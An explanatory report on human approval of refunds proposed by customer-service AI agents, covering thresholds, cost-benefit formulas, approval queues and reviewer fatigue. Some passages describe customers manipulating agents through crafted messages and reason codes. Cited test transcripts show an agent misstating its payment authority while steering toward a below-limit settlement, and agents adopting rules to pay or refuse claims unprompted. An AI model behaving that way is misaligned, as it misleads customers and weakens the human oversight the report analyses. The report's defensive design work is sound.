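# Human approval of refunds and concessions proposed by AI agents: delay, cost and loss of scrutiny

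## How a refund request passes through human approval

A customer-service AI agent is a program that runs on a large language model, talks with a firm's customers and acts in the firm's systems. It can look up an order, start a return and, increasingly, pay money back. Older chatbots followed a script and mostly answered questions. CX Today's trade-press article *Amazon’s AgentCore Moment* uses refunds to explain the difference, saying that a firm now gives the agent a goal and a policy to follow instead of exact instructions for processing a refund.

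That leaves the agent with some discretion over the firm's money. Firms often limit that discretion with an approval gate, where the agent's proposed action waits until a person, the approver, approves or rejects it. Usually only the larger sums need approval. The gate can cover refunds and other concessions, meaning anything of value that a customer gets beyond the standard terms, such as a credit, a discount, a waived fee or a refund outside policy.

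### What refund agents do now

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells contact-centre software that it now calls Amazon Connect Customer. In November 2025 AWS announced two kinds of agent for it on the same day. AWS's *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes an agent that works beside a human representative. It pulls up the order history, calculates the refund and starts the return while the representative deals with the customer. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes the second kind, which talks to customers directly, by voice or message, and takes action itself.

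On 30 November 2026, the company added three more capabilities (PYMNTS, *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds*, 2026). The most relevant to refunds is called Resolutions. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, gives the example of a customer who received the wrong item. The agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates the return address and issues the refund. It turns to a person only if the refund exceeds pre-approved limits or the case needs human judgment. Before this, Wheatley writes, a return meant calling in a person, often while the customer waited on hold.

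Amazon intends Resolutions to handle much more than wrong items. Its release note, which Releasebot's *Amazon Connect Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces, lists dispute resolution, fraud investigations, insurance claims and loan applications alongside refund requests. Agents run each case from intake to the end, and human specialists "step in for approvals and exceptions". This is Amazon's description of its own product, so it is good evidence of what firms can now buy but not of how well it works. Resolutions makes refunds itself and has a person approve some of them, whereas the 2025 assistant helped a person make them.

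Firms keep a human approver partly because the agent acts on what customers type, and some customers lie. A few will try to manipulate the agent with carefully written messages. The same agent also handles every conversation, so if it misreads one clause of the returns policy, it may repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Money is also much easier to withhold than to recover. A firm can accept these risks on a $15 refund, but it has more reason to want a second look, and a named employee who made the decision, when the refund is $420.

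### An invented retailer

The numbers from here on are for a made-up online retailer whose agent proposes 2,000 refunds a day. In every size band, 2% of these are bad requests, meaning that a careful, fully informed reviewer would reject them.

| Size of refund | Proposed per day | Mean | Total value | Bad requests | Value of bad requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 1,600 | $22 | $35,200 | 32 | $704 |
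| $50 to $200 | 300 | $95 | $28,500 | 6 | $570 |
| Above $200 | 100 | $420 | $42,000 | 2 | $840 |
| All | 2,000 | $52.85 | $105,700 | 40 | $2,114 |

A review takes an approver 4 minutes, and the approver costs $30 an hour, so each review costs $2.

These figures are assumptions and don't come from a real firm. The flat 2% is probably the least realistic, because bad requests would bunch up in one band if cheats chose large refunds, which pay more, or small ones, which nobody checks. The value of bad requests in the table also assumes that each one is of average size for its band. The general pattern of many small refunds and a few large ones seems likely to hold at real firms. Here the top band holds 5% of the requests and about 40% of the money.

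### One request for $420

Suppose the retailer sets its threshold at $200, so any proposed refund above that amount must go to an approver. A customer opens a chat about a $420 espresso machine that arrived 41 days ago. The returns policy allows 30 days. She writes that the machine stopped heating in the third week and that she emailed the shop on day 26 but got no reply.

The agent looks up the order and finds the price, the delivery date and an unanswered email from the customer, dated day 26. It concludes that the return is late because the shop did not reply, and it proposes a full refund as an exception to policy. The proposal is a payment instruction that the payment system will not carry out until it receives a further signal.

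The request then reaches the threshold test, which sends it to a person because $420 is more than $200. In its guidance for agent builders, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS insists that fixed rules should make the final decision about whether a request needs approval. A customer's message could mislead a language model into classing a risky request as routine, but it can't change the result of comparing two amounts. AWS does allow a model's opinion as an extra input, provided that a rule rechecks it. It also suggests adding signals such as how frequent such requests are, where they come from and whether anything odd has happened recently. With a rule that uses these signals, a customer's fourth refund in a month could go to an approver whatever its size.

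By this standard, the second trigger in Amazon's contact-centre product looks weaker than the first. Unlike a refund limit, "human judgment is required" is not a rule, and if the agent itself decides when a case needs judgment, a persuasive customer can influence the decision.

A firm also has to make sure that the agent cannot bypass human approval. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원*, a Korean news report, describes one way to do this. AWS now lets an agent start a workflow that the firm has already built in Step Functions, an AWS service that runs business processes one step at a time. The agent chooses when to start the refund workflow and supplies the order number and the reason. The eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment then run in the order the firm set, and the agent cannot skip or rearrange them. However, the workflow does not ensure that the reason for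 the refund is true, because the agent still writes it.

The request now joins a queue. In Step Functions, as AWS explains, the workflow issues a token that identifies the paused request, then waits. An approval application shows the case to the approver and later returns the token with a signal for success or failure. The workflow continues only after it receives that signal. AWS also offers a simpler method, in which the agent pauses and asks the person using the application to answer yes or no. That suits cases where the user and the approver are the same person, but not this refund, where the user is the customer.

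The approver first sees the case summary, the agent's written account of the request. AWS warns that if reviewers see only the proposed action, the review becomes a formality. It recommends giving them the agent's reasoning, the data the agent used and the likely consequences, with the key factors first so that they don't have to search through raw logs. For the espresso machine, the summary might give the price, the 41 days, the unanswered email and the recommendation to refund.

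Now suppose that the email from day 26 was about a coffee grinder from a different order. Every fact in the summary is still correct, but there is no longer a case for an exception, and the request should be rejected. An approver who opens the email will see this within seconds, but one who reads only the summary will probably approve the request. People tend to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which is known as automation bias.

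If she approves, the workflow pays the $420. If she rejects, the agent tells the customer. She may also do neither, because she is ill or has 60 other cases open. AWS regards an approval gate without a time limit as a design fault. When the time runs out, the case should pass to a second reviewer or a manager, or the system should fall back on a safe default, which AWS considers to be blocking the action in most cases. Blocking is clearly right for deleting a database, but for a refund it is safe only for the firm, since a customer with a valid claim goes unpaid when nobody reviews the case.

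The last step is to record the decision. AWS advises firms to log who reviewed the request, when the notification was sent and answered, what action was proposed, what the reviewer decided, and whether the case was escalated. Firms can also record the agent's reasoning and actions. AWS's *Release notes for Connect Customer* (2026) describe step-by-step traces of both on voice calls, from which a manager can tell whether the agent reasoned badly, sent a wrong value to another system or timed out. With a similar trace for the espresso machine case, an auditor could find where the agent mistook an email about a grinder for one about the machine. The approval log would show how long the request waited and who approved it, but not whether the reviewer opened the email.

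### Two errors and a delay

If an approver accepts a bad request, the retailer loses up to $420, minus the value of the returned machine. The customer bears the loss when she rejects a valid request, which is a wrongful refusal.

A refund request can fall outside policy and still deserve approval. The espresso refund breaks the 30-day rule in both versions, but in the first a careful reviewer would grant it anyway, because the customer reported the fault in time. An approver who only enforced the written policy would reject both and be wrong about the first. Such exceptions are a large part of why the step needs a person, since an automated check could enforce the 30-day limit for free.

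The errors also differ in who notices them. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund knows at once and may complain, dispute the charge with her bank or shop elsewhere, but nobody complains about a refund they should not have had. A firm that judges its approvers by complaints will therefore hear about wrongful refusals but almost never about wrongful refunds. Judging approvers by the money they withhold is no better, because a wrongful refusal then counts as a saving.

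When bad requests are this rare, even a low rate of wrongful refusal can account for a large share of rejections. Of the retailer's 100 large refunds a day, 2 are bad and 98 are valid. Suppose an approver rejects both bad ones, so her catch rate, the share of bad requests reaching her that she rejects, is 100%. If she also wrongly refuses 2% of the valid ones, she rejects about two more requests a day, and roughly half the customers she turns away had valid requests.

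Even when the approver makes no mistakes, all 100 customers have to wait, including the 98 whose requests should pass the check. The check takes four minutes, but the wait depends on when somebody gets to it. If approvers work office hours, a request that arrives on Friday evening may sit until Monday.

### Which actions should go to a person

AWS's guidance recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk and stopping the agent only where a person's judgment would change the outcome. AWS warns that an agent has no limits if none of its actions go to a person, but that reviewers who see every action tire and start approving requests without examining them. It offers no measurements to support this claim about approval fatigue, the fall in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. It also tells firms to check their approval data periodically for signs of fatigue and adjust the risk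 tiers.

AWS proposes a baseline with three tiers. An agent may read data freely. Low-risk changes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletions and messages to people outside the firm need stricter approval, but AWS defines "stricter" loosely. It can mean one reviewer, several, or approval through a separate channel.

Taken literally, this puts every refund in the top tier, including the $22 ones. The retailer would need 2,000 four-minute reviews a day, which is 133 hours of work, or about 17 people on eight-hour shifts. AWS warns against this kind of overload, and Amazon's own refund agents issue refunds within the company's limits without waiting for human approval. Classifying small refunds as low-risk would not solve the problem, because the baseline still calls for one reviewer for a low-risk change.

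An exception that AWS calls a persistent trust grant reconciles the two. A reviewer approves a pattern of action once, and later actions that fit the pattern go ahead without a fresh approval. A refund threshold is in effect such a grant, because someone has approved all refunds up to $200 in advance. AWS says each grant should cover a narrow, specific kind of action, and the firm should be able to audit and revoke it. For riskier actions, the firm should either rule out grants or reconfirm them on a fixed schedule. It should never allow grants of unlimited scope.

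AWS acknowledges that, under a grant, people exercise judgment when they make the grant rather than in each case. At the retailer, whoever sets the $200 limit is deciding 1,900 refunds a day that no approver will see. These refunds total $63,700 a day, and 38 of them, totaling $1,274, are bad.

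## Setting the dollar threshold for human approval

The retailer's $200 threshold has so far been arbitrary. A firm can choose a better one by comparing the cost of a review with the amount the review is likely to save.

Suppose a request has a probability p of being bad, and the firm loses an amount L if it pays a bad one. If the agent pays without review, the expected loss is p × L. If an approver looks first, she stops a share d of the bad requests, where d is her catch rate, and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L. The review therefore saves p × d × L on average. Against this the firm has to set c, the cost of the approver's time, as well as the cost of making customers wait and the cost of wrongful refusals. Review pays when

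p × d × L > c + cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives much the same rule for deciding when a person should check what software has read off an invoice or a bank statement. In Lonkar's version, review is worthwhile if the software's chance of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. Substituting p × (1 − d) for r gives p × d × L > c. Lonkar leaves out delay and the errors that reviewers introduce, but notes that a practical model may need both.

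### The retailer's break-even amount

At the retailer, p is 2% and c is $2. If we ignore delay and wrongful refusals for now, review breaks even at a refund of $2 ÷ (0.02 × d), or $100 divided by the catch rate, d.

| Catch rate | Break-even refund | Daily gain from reviewing all refunds above $200 | Daily gain from reviewing all refunds of $50 to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $640 | −$30 |
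| 50% | $200 | $220 | −$315 |
| 24% | $417 | $2 | −$463 |
| 13.6% | $735 | −$86 | −$522 |

A $200 threshold is therefore right only if the approver catches about half of the bad requests. Reviewing all requests above $200, where the mean refund is $420, is worthwhile overall if she catches more than about 24% of the bad ones. If she catches only 13.6%, which is poor but plausible once approvals pile up, the retailer would do better to pay all these refunds without review.

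Reviewing the whole middle band loses money even if the approver catches every bad request, because the 300 reviews cost $600 and the bad requests total only $570. Some larger refunds in the band are still worth reviewing. Each review costs $2, so a perfect approver should check a $150 refund, where the expected loss is $3, but not a $60 one. The threshold should therefore be the amount at which the expected loss on a single refund equals the cost of reviewing it, not the edge of a band that is worth reviewing on average.

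The break-even amount rises as checking gets worse, because a review that rarely catches anything is worth paying for only when a lot of money is at stake. A firm with careless approvers should therefore send them fewer requests or pay for better reviews. If spending 8 minutes per case instead of 4 raised the catch rate from 24% to 60%, the top band would go from roughly breaking even to gaining $104 a day, despite the doubled cost.

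The catch rate may also depend on the threshold, since a lower threshold gives each approver more cases. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as their workload grows. In that simulation, more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer reviewed every action than when they reviewed 64% to 72% of actions.

Wrongful refusals raise the break-even amount further. If the approver refuses 2% of valid requests, and each refusal costs the retailer $50 in lost future business, the cost of each review rises by about $1. The break-even refund with perfect checking then rises from $100 to about $149, and the catch rate required for the top band rises from 24% to about 35%. Delay also adds to the cost, and adds more when approvers are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this by including in the cost of each minute of review the extra waiting it causes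 for tasks later in the queue.

### Changing the risk and the loss

The first assumption to drop is that 2% of requests are bad in every band. If 5% of requests in the middle band were bad, reviewing that band would save more than it cost as long as the approver caught more than 42% of the bad ones. If only 1% of requests in the top band were bad, she would have to catch 48% of the bad ones there to justify her time.

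A firm should also be careful when estimating p from requests it already reviews. Some customers may avoid making false claims above $200 because they expect a person to check them. If so, p is low partly because of the review and would rise if the firm stopped reviewing. The formula counts only the bad requests that an approver catches, so it undervalues review that also deters false claims.

L may also differ from the refund amount. If the customer sends back the $420 espresso machine and the retailer resells it for $250, a bad refund costs only $170, and review saves money only if the catch rate is above 59%. But a customer who gets away with one false claim may make another. If each bad payment leads to two more of the same size, the loss is $1,260, and a catch rate of 8% is enough for review to save money.

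Store credit costs the firm less than cash. If goods cost the retailer 60% of their selling price, a $420 credit costs it $252 when the customer spends it. The retailer can also cancel a bad credit if it finds the mistake before then. If it cancelled half of its bad credits, the average loss would be $126, and the break-even amount with perfect checking would rise from $100 to about $333. A single threshold for cash and credit is therefore hard to justify, although it is simpler to run. The loss on a waived fee may be smaller still if the firm would not have collected the fee anyway.

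These calculations treat each refund as a separate risk, but an agent's mistakes can spread, for instance when it treats an earlier wrong refund as a precedent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model in which the expected harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If mistakes don't spread, the best policy for any one type of action is to review either all such actions or none. If they do, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm from a single one is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the paper's worked example, harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

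This barely changes the answer for the retailer's smallest refunds. Each has an expected loss of 44 cents, and spreading would have to nearly triple that, to about $1.22, before reviewing any of them made sense, even with a perfect approver.

### Published limits for refund agents

Most published limits are examples in technical documentation or advice from vendors, so they reflect what people consider reasonable but provide very little evidence of what works. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a $500 refund limit to illustrate Cedar, a language for writing permission rules that software enforces outside the model. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. In another AWS tutorial, the agent may refund anything under $1,000.

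Some of the suggestions from people building such agents are lower. In a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer working on a support agent for Shopify stores proposes allowing refunds of up to $200 or the value of the order without the merchant's approval. SimbaVoice's *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns* suggests a limit of $50 for an ordinary return within the allowed period and $100 for a shipping problem that is clearly the firm's fault. For expense claims, the consultancy Xebia gives an example in which an agent may approve only amounts below 50. Griefer (2026), the president of a payments company, argues in *When AI Agents Get It Wrong, Who Takes the Call?* that a person should sign off on disputed "high-value" chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses), but gives no figure.

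A firm can use the formula to find which assumptions would justify each of these thresholds. With the retailer's costs and 2% of requests bad, a $50 threshold loses money even if approvers catch every bad request. With approvers that accurate, it would make sense if 4% of requests were bad, or if a review took two minutes instead of four. A $1,000 threshold would be right if 2% of requests were bad and approvers caught only 10% of them.

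SimbaVoice's two limits let the agent approve larger refunds when the reason for the refund makes a bad request less likely. This works only if the agent can't freely choose which reason to record. Otherwise, a customer could double the limit by persuading the agent to record a late return as a shipping problem.

### Requests just below the limit

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to keep requests below it. The best evidence comes from government purchasing, where officials can use a quicker procedure with less scrutiny for contracts below a set value.

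*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) examined Colombian purchases from 2015 to 2026 and found 49,631 more just below the limit for small purchases than a smooth distribution would predict. This excess made up 86% of all purchases in the last 5% below the limit. The limits change every January with the minimum wage, and the cluster moves with them, which suggests that it isn't simply due to officials preferring round numbers. The same test at the previous year's limit found no cluster.

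Officials elsewhere behave similarly. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that Czech purchases clustered below newly introduced thresholds. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found a spike of US federal contracts just below a limit that rose from $100,000 to $150,000 in 2011. In Italy, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found manipulation in administrations led by appointed officials but none in those led by elected ones. In Colombia, however, elected governments manipulated purchases more.

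Splitting large purchases into several small ones seems to explain little of the clustering. Carril concluded that splitting did not produce the American spike. In Colombia, purchases just below the limit were no more likely than much smaller ones to have a similar purchase by the same agency within 45 days, although they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier. Many contracts were made smaller instead. Of the Colombian contracts that officials had reduced to fit below the higher limit for open tenders, 46% ended up above it after later additions.

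Carril also estimated that the American limit should be $345,000, more than twice the limit then in force. Complying with the full rules cost about $12,800 per contract, and officials acting in the government's interest handled over 82% of purchases. As in the retailer's formula, expensive checks and few bad cases both justify a high threshold.

A purchasing official knows the approval limit and sets the contract's value, while a customer seeking a refund usually knows neither the limit nor who decides. But if a $190 claim is paid at once and a $210 claim takes two days, somebody will notice and tell others. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that remember past cases, includes a scenario in which an agent generalizes from a few small refunds to a rule of paying minor claims without investigation, which encourages abuse. So far this risk is only hypothetical. There seems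 to be little published evidence on clustering in refunds or expense claims, so the purchasing studies are the best guide available, though they involve far larger sums.

Splitting a claim to avoid review hurts the retailer much more than reducing it. Suppose a dishonest customer cuts a $420 claim to $199 and the agent pays it, so the retailer loses $199. Had the customer claimed the full amount, an approver who catches half of bad requests would have let through $210 on average, and her time would have cost another $2, so the lower claim leaves the retailer slightly better off. If the customer instead makes three claims of $140, the agent pays each one without human review and the retailer loses the whole $420.

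An honest customer who settles for $199 on a valid $420 claim loses $221. The agent may steer her toward that settlement, particularly if its instructions favor closing cases without human help. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test transcript that shows how this could begin. An agent with authority to refund up to $500 received a request for $899. It correctly opened a ticket for the full amount, but wrote that a billing administrator would "handle the remainder", as if it could pay the first $500 itself. It also asked whether the customer would prefer a partial refund for the period when the product was faulty, which could have fallen below $500. This agent did not settle below its limit, and one transcript cannot show how often others do.

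A firm can reduce the problem by applying the threshold to the value of the claim as well as the proposed payment. A $420 complaint that the agent offers to settle for $199 would still go to an approver.

### Cumulative limits

The threshold has to cover several refunds together, so that a large refund can't avoid approval by being split into smaller ones. Banks have long dealt with this problem, because a thief with a stolen card can make many small contactless payments. Under the EU rules on EUR-Lex, a customer can make a contactless payment of up to €50 without further proof of identity if payments since the last check total no more than €150 or number no more than five.

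The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the cumulative limit in that rule is either the number of payments or the total amount, not both. A bank that counts payments can therefore allow five of €50, a total of €250, without a check. A retailer that writes "three refunds or $200 a month" into its rules should say that whichever limit is reached first applies. If only the count applied, a customer could collect three refunds of $199, totaling $597.

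ACGP's *Case Study*, which shows sample settings from a project on rules for AI agents, combines a $500 limit per refund with limits per customer of $750 a day and $1,500 a week. These settings would stop a rush of claims, but a customer who spread claims out could still collect $6,000 in four weeks. A longer window deals with this better. If the retailer required approval for any refund that took a customer's 30-day total above $200, the second of three $140 claims would trigger a review.

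Cumulative limits send requests from honest customers who buy a lot to the approver, and a cheat can get around the limits by opening new accounts. Linking accounts that share a payment card or delivery address makes this harder, but it will sometimes link members of the same household.

A limit on total refunds across all customers guards against mistakes by the agent. The retailer's agent normally pays $63,700 a day in refunds of up to $200. Suppose it misreads a policy and pays an extra 500 refunds a day, averaging $95 each. If the mistakes are spread evenly, a daily limit of $80,000 would halt payments about 72% of the way through the day, after the retailer had lost about $34,000. An hourly limit would halt payments sooner, but it would also stop valid refunds more often, for example on the Monday after a big sale.

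### Amount alone, or amount and risk

A flat amount is easy to understand and requires no estimates. Thompsett (2026) makes this point about contactless cards in the UK, where banks did not need to judge the risk of each payment while the £100 limit was in force. FStech's *FCA contactless limit removal takes effect* reports that the regulator removed that limit in March 2026, along with the PIN check after £300 or five taps. Banks may now set their own limits if they have strong fraud controls, but most of the providers that MoneySavingExpert (2026) asked did not plan to allow larger payments at launch. They may have been cautious, but this suggests that freedom to judge risk is of little use to a firm until it has a good way of judging it.

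A threshold could also take risk into account, because the refund amount alone is a poor guide to expected loss. A $120 refund with a 10% chance of being bad has an expected loss of $12, compared with $8.40 for the retailer's average large refund. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that a firm that can do only a fixed number of reviews should review the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review will then save no more than the one before.

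Suppose the retailer finds two signals that help identify bad requests. In the middle band, 30 of the 300 daily requests come from customers with several recent refunds, and these include 3 of the band's 6 bad requests. In the top band, the warehouse has already received and inspected the goods for half of the 100 requests, and only 0.5% of those are bad, compared with 3.5% of the rest. The retailer could review those 30 middle-band requests and the 50 top-band requests whose goods have not been inspected.

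| Rule | Reviews per day | Cost | Bad requests reviewed | Their value | Daily gain at a 50% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above $200 | 100 | $200 | 2 | $840 | $220 |
| Amount and risk | 80 | $160 | 4.75 | $1,020 | $350 |

The combined rule costs less and sends more than twice as many bad requests to human approval. The size of the gain depends on invented signals, and real ones may be weaker. Signals also become less useful over time, since customers can learn to avoid triggering them.

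An approval rule can use the agent's own confidence as the risk signal. In an AWS example, an agent may renew food benefits by itself only if the claimant's income has not changed and the confidence score is at least 0.92. If the agent's confidence were reliable, the right cutoff would be easy to calculate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that, if the reviewer is always right, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of an error. At $2 a review, the agent would need to be 99.5% sure to pay $420 on its own, but only 91% sure to pay $22.

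Their experiments suggest that language models apply such a rule poorly without help. The researchers gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, stated how accurate a simple prediction would be, and asked each model to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, switched only at about 91%. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons. One small model's share of correct choices rose only from 62% to 64% when it was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 87% when it was told the same and given more room to reason.

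Today's best models are stronger than these and may well do better. But the point at which an agent escalates could still change whenever the firm changes models, which is a good reason to calculate that point outside the agent.

The EU's payment rules combine amount and risk without relying on anyone's confidence. For online card payments, a provider may skip the identity check up to €100 if its measured fraud rate is at most 0.13%, up to €250 if it is at most 0.06%, and up to €500 if it is at most 0.01%. The payment must also have none of the listed warning signs, such as unusual spending or a strange location. A provider whose fraud rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for that range of amounts until the rate has been back within the limit for a quarter.

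A retailer could copy this by letting the agent pay up to $200 without human review while measured losses stay low, and cutting the limit to $100 when they rise. It would have to audit some of the payments below the limit to measure those losses. Requests with warning signs, such as repeated refunds, should go to a person rather than be refused automatically. In another *MemEvoBench* scenario, an agent reads on a forum that customers who return more than 15% of their orders are trying to cheat, and it starts declining every request from them for a refund that doesn't require returning the item.

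## How approval queues delay customers

The break-even formula includes a cost of delay, which the retailer has so far mostly left out of its calculations. To estimate that cost, a firm needs to know how long requests wait for an approver. The wait depends less on how long each review takes than on how close the approver is to being fully busy.

### One approver

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, needs three quantities here. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the approver per hour. The service rate, μ, is the number she could review per hour if she worked without a break. Utilization, ρ, is λ ÷ μ, the share of her time that reviews take up. For a single approver,

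mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

The wait ends when she opens the request, and the review itself then takes about 4 minutes.

Suppose the retailer's 2,000 daily refunds all arrive during a 10-hour working day. With a $200 threshold, 10 requests an hour go to an approver who can review 15. She is busy 67% of the time, and the mean wait is 0.67 ÷ 5 hours, or 8 minutes. If requests rise 40% to 14 an hour, she can still keep up, but the mean wait settles at 56 minutes, seven times as long.

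This happens because she can't save up her idle minutes. Requests arrive in bunches, and she can clear a backlog only in the time that new requests leave free. At 10 requests an hour, she has room for 5 extra reviews an hour, so a backlog of 10 takes about two hours to clear. At 14, she has room for one, so the same backlog takes about ten hours, and another bunch will probably arrive first. At 15, she has no spare time, and the queue grows without limit. The 56 minutes is a long-run average. If she started with an empty queue, delays would take several working days to reach that level, with each evening's unfinished requests carried over to the morning.

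Each request also delays the ones behind it. At 10 requests an hour, one more adds 32 minutes of waiting in total, including its own 8-minute wait. At 14 an hour, it adds about 15 hours, spread over many customers. If an hour of waiting costs the retailer $1 in goodwill, an extra request at 14 an hour costs about $15 in delay and $2 in wages. With perfect checking, the break-even refund then rises from $100 to about $850, compared with about $127 at 10 an hour.

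The simple formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the approver takes them in order and that nobody gives up. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that drops this last assumption:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × mean review time

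Here v is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. When review times are exponentially distributed, v is 1 and the two formulas agree. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the retailer's mean wait would fall from 8 minutes to 4. If 90% of reviews took 2 minutes and the rest took 22, the average review would still take 4 minutes, but the mean wait would be 13 minutes.

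An AI agent may make handling times more uneven. Most of its cases are quick to check, but a few of its mistakes get past the approver and come back as complaints that take a long time to sort out. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a task takes a team an hour on average without AI and 51 minutes with it, including later repairs. At one task every two hours, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about three every four hours, because the time it saves then matters more than the unevenness. The example is theoretical, but it gives firms a good reason to record the spread of review times as well as the average.

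### Several approvers

With a $50 threshold, the retailer sends 400 requests a day to approvers, or 40 an hour. It needs at least three of them, since two can do only 30. For c approvers sharing one queue, utilization is λ ÷ (c × μ), and the mean wait comes from the Erlang C formula:

mean wait = P / (cμ − λ)

P is the probability that a new request finds every approver busy. To calculate it, let a = λ ÷ μ, and let

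B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ))

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

Then P = B / (S + B). This formula rests on the same assumptions as the one for a single approver, and also assumes that all approvers work at the same speed and that none sits idle while a request is waiting. With three approvers, a is 2.67, B is 28.4 and S is 7.2, so P is 80% and the mean wait is 0.80 ÷ 5 hours, or about 10 minutes.

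| Threshold | Requests per hour | Approvers | Utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 10 | 1 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| $200, busier period | 14 | 1 | 93% | 56 minutes |
| $50 | 40 | 3 | 89% | about 10 minutes |
| $50 | 40 | 4 | 67% | about 1 minute |

Adding a fourth approver cuts the wait by almost 90%, but the team is then idle for a third of its paid time. Customers wait far less with four approvers at 67% utilization than with one at 67%, because all four are unlikely to be busy at once.

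In *SARC*, a design for building legal and company rules into an agent's software, Besanson (2026) applies the same formula to requests that agents send to people. Besanson concludes that a firm can't choose its approval rule separately from its staffing, because the rule determines how fast requests arrive. A manager who lowers the approval threshold from $200 to $50 without hiring anyone sends 40 requests an hour to a person who can review 15.

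### Peaks, nights and returned cases

At 10 requests an hour, the mean wait is 8 minutes, but few customers wait about that long. A third don't wait at all, while about 5% wait longer than half an hour. At 14 requests an hour, one in eight customers waits more than two hours.

Requests also arrive less steadily than the formula assumes. Suppose a courier's tracking system fails and the retailer's large requests jump from 10 to 25 an hour for three hours. The approver falls behind by 10 an hour, so the backlog reaches 30 and the last customer in the surge waits about two hours. When arrivals return to normal, she can reduce the backlog by only 5 an hour, so clearing it takes another six hours. The weeks after a holiday are worse, because the extra returns keep coming.

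Nights add even more delay. If 30 of the 100 large requests arrive in the 14 hours when nobody is on duty, those customers wait about eight hours on average, and the backlog then delays people who write in during the morning. The mean wait over all 100 requests is about 2 hours 40 minutes. The approver is still busy for only two-thirds of her day, so a manager who looks at her utilization would not see the problem.

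Some requests go through the queue more than once. If the approver returns 20% of cases for a photo or a receipt, and 20% of those again when they come back, her 10 requests an hour become 12.5 reviews. The mean wait rises from 8 to 20 minutes for each pass, and customers whose cases are returned also wait for as long as they take to reply. At 12 new requests an hour she would have 15 reviews an hour, which is her full capacity, and the mean wait would keep growing. The agent could avoid much of this delay by collecting the usual evidence before it submits the case.

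### What customers do while they wait

There seems to be little published evidence on how customers react to waiting for approval in particular. The closest research compares instant refunds with ordinary ones. *Using instant refunds to improve online return experiences* reports two experiments in which people imagined an online purchase. One scenario was set before the return and the other after it. Only some participants read that the shop offered instant refunds. According to Ariyh's summary, *Give instant refunds*, people saw the faster process as fairer and as a sign that the company cared about them. Instant refunds did not lead participants to return more.

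This is weak evidence about approval queues. The purchase was an imaginary coat, and the researchers did not measure fraud. A card refund also usually takes days to reach the customer's account, so an extra 8 minutes before the shop sends it hardly matters to someone who has left the chat. The wait probably hurts most when a customer is waiting in the chat for an answer, or when a night or weekend extends the delay from minutes to days.

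Customers who lose patience can add to the queue. At 14 requests an hour the approver has 4 minutes to spare, which two customers asking for news would use up at 2 minutes each. Others dispute the charge with their bank. This usually costs the retailer a fee, and the retailer may pay the same customer twice if the approver then grants the refund. Some customers give up, though most of them had valid claims. Their leaving looks like an improvement on paper because the queue gets shorter and the retailer keeps the money. A firm should therefore count abandoned requests separately and include them when it measures waiting times.

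Telling customers what is happening helps, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for connecting agents to company software in which the system returns an estimated wait when a request needs approval. The agent can tell the customer that the request is pending, carry on with the conversation and come back with the decision, so the customer can close the chat in the meantime. The estimate should come from the current queue, because an average of 8 minutes would be far too low on the morning after an outage.

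### Hurried reviews

The easiest way to shorten a queue is to check requests less carefully. If the approver who receives 14 requests an hour cuts her reviews from 4 minutes to 3, she can do 20 an hour, and the mean wait falls from 56 minutes to 7. Her manager will notice the shorter wait at once. If the faster reviews also lower her catch rate from 50% to 40%, the retailer will lose about $118 more a day without any customer complaining.

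Bartolucci and Vivo show that even a perfectly rational reviewer would behave like this. In their model a reviewer glances at each AI output, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and examines it only if that probability is above

cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × loss from an error)

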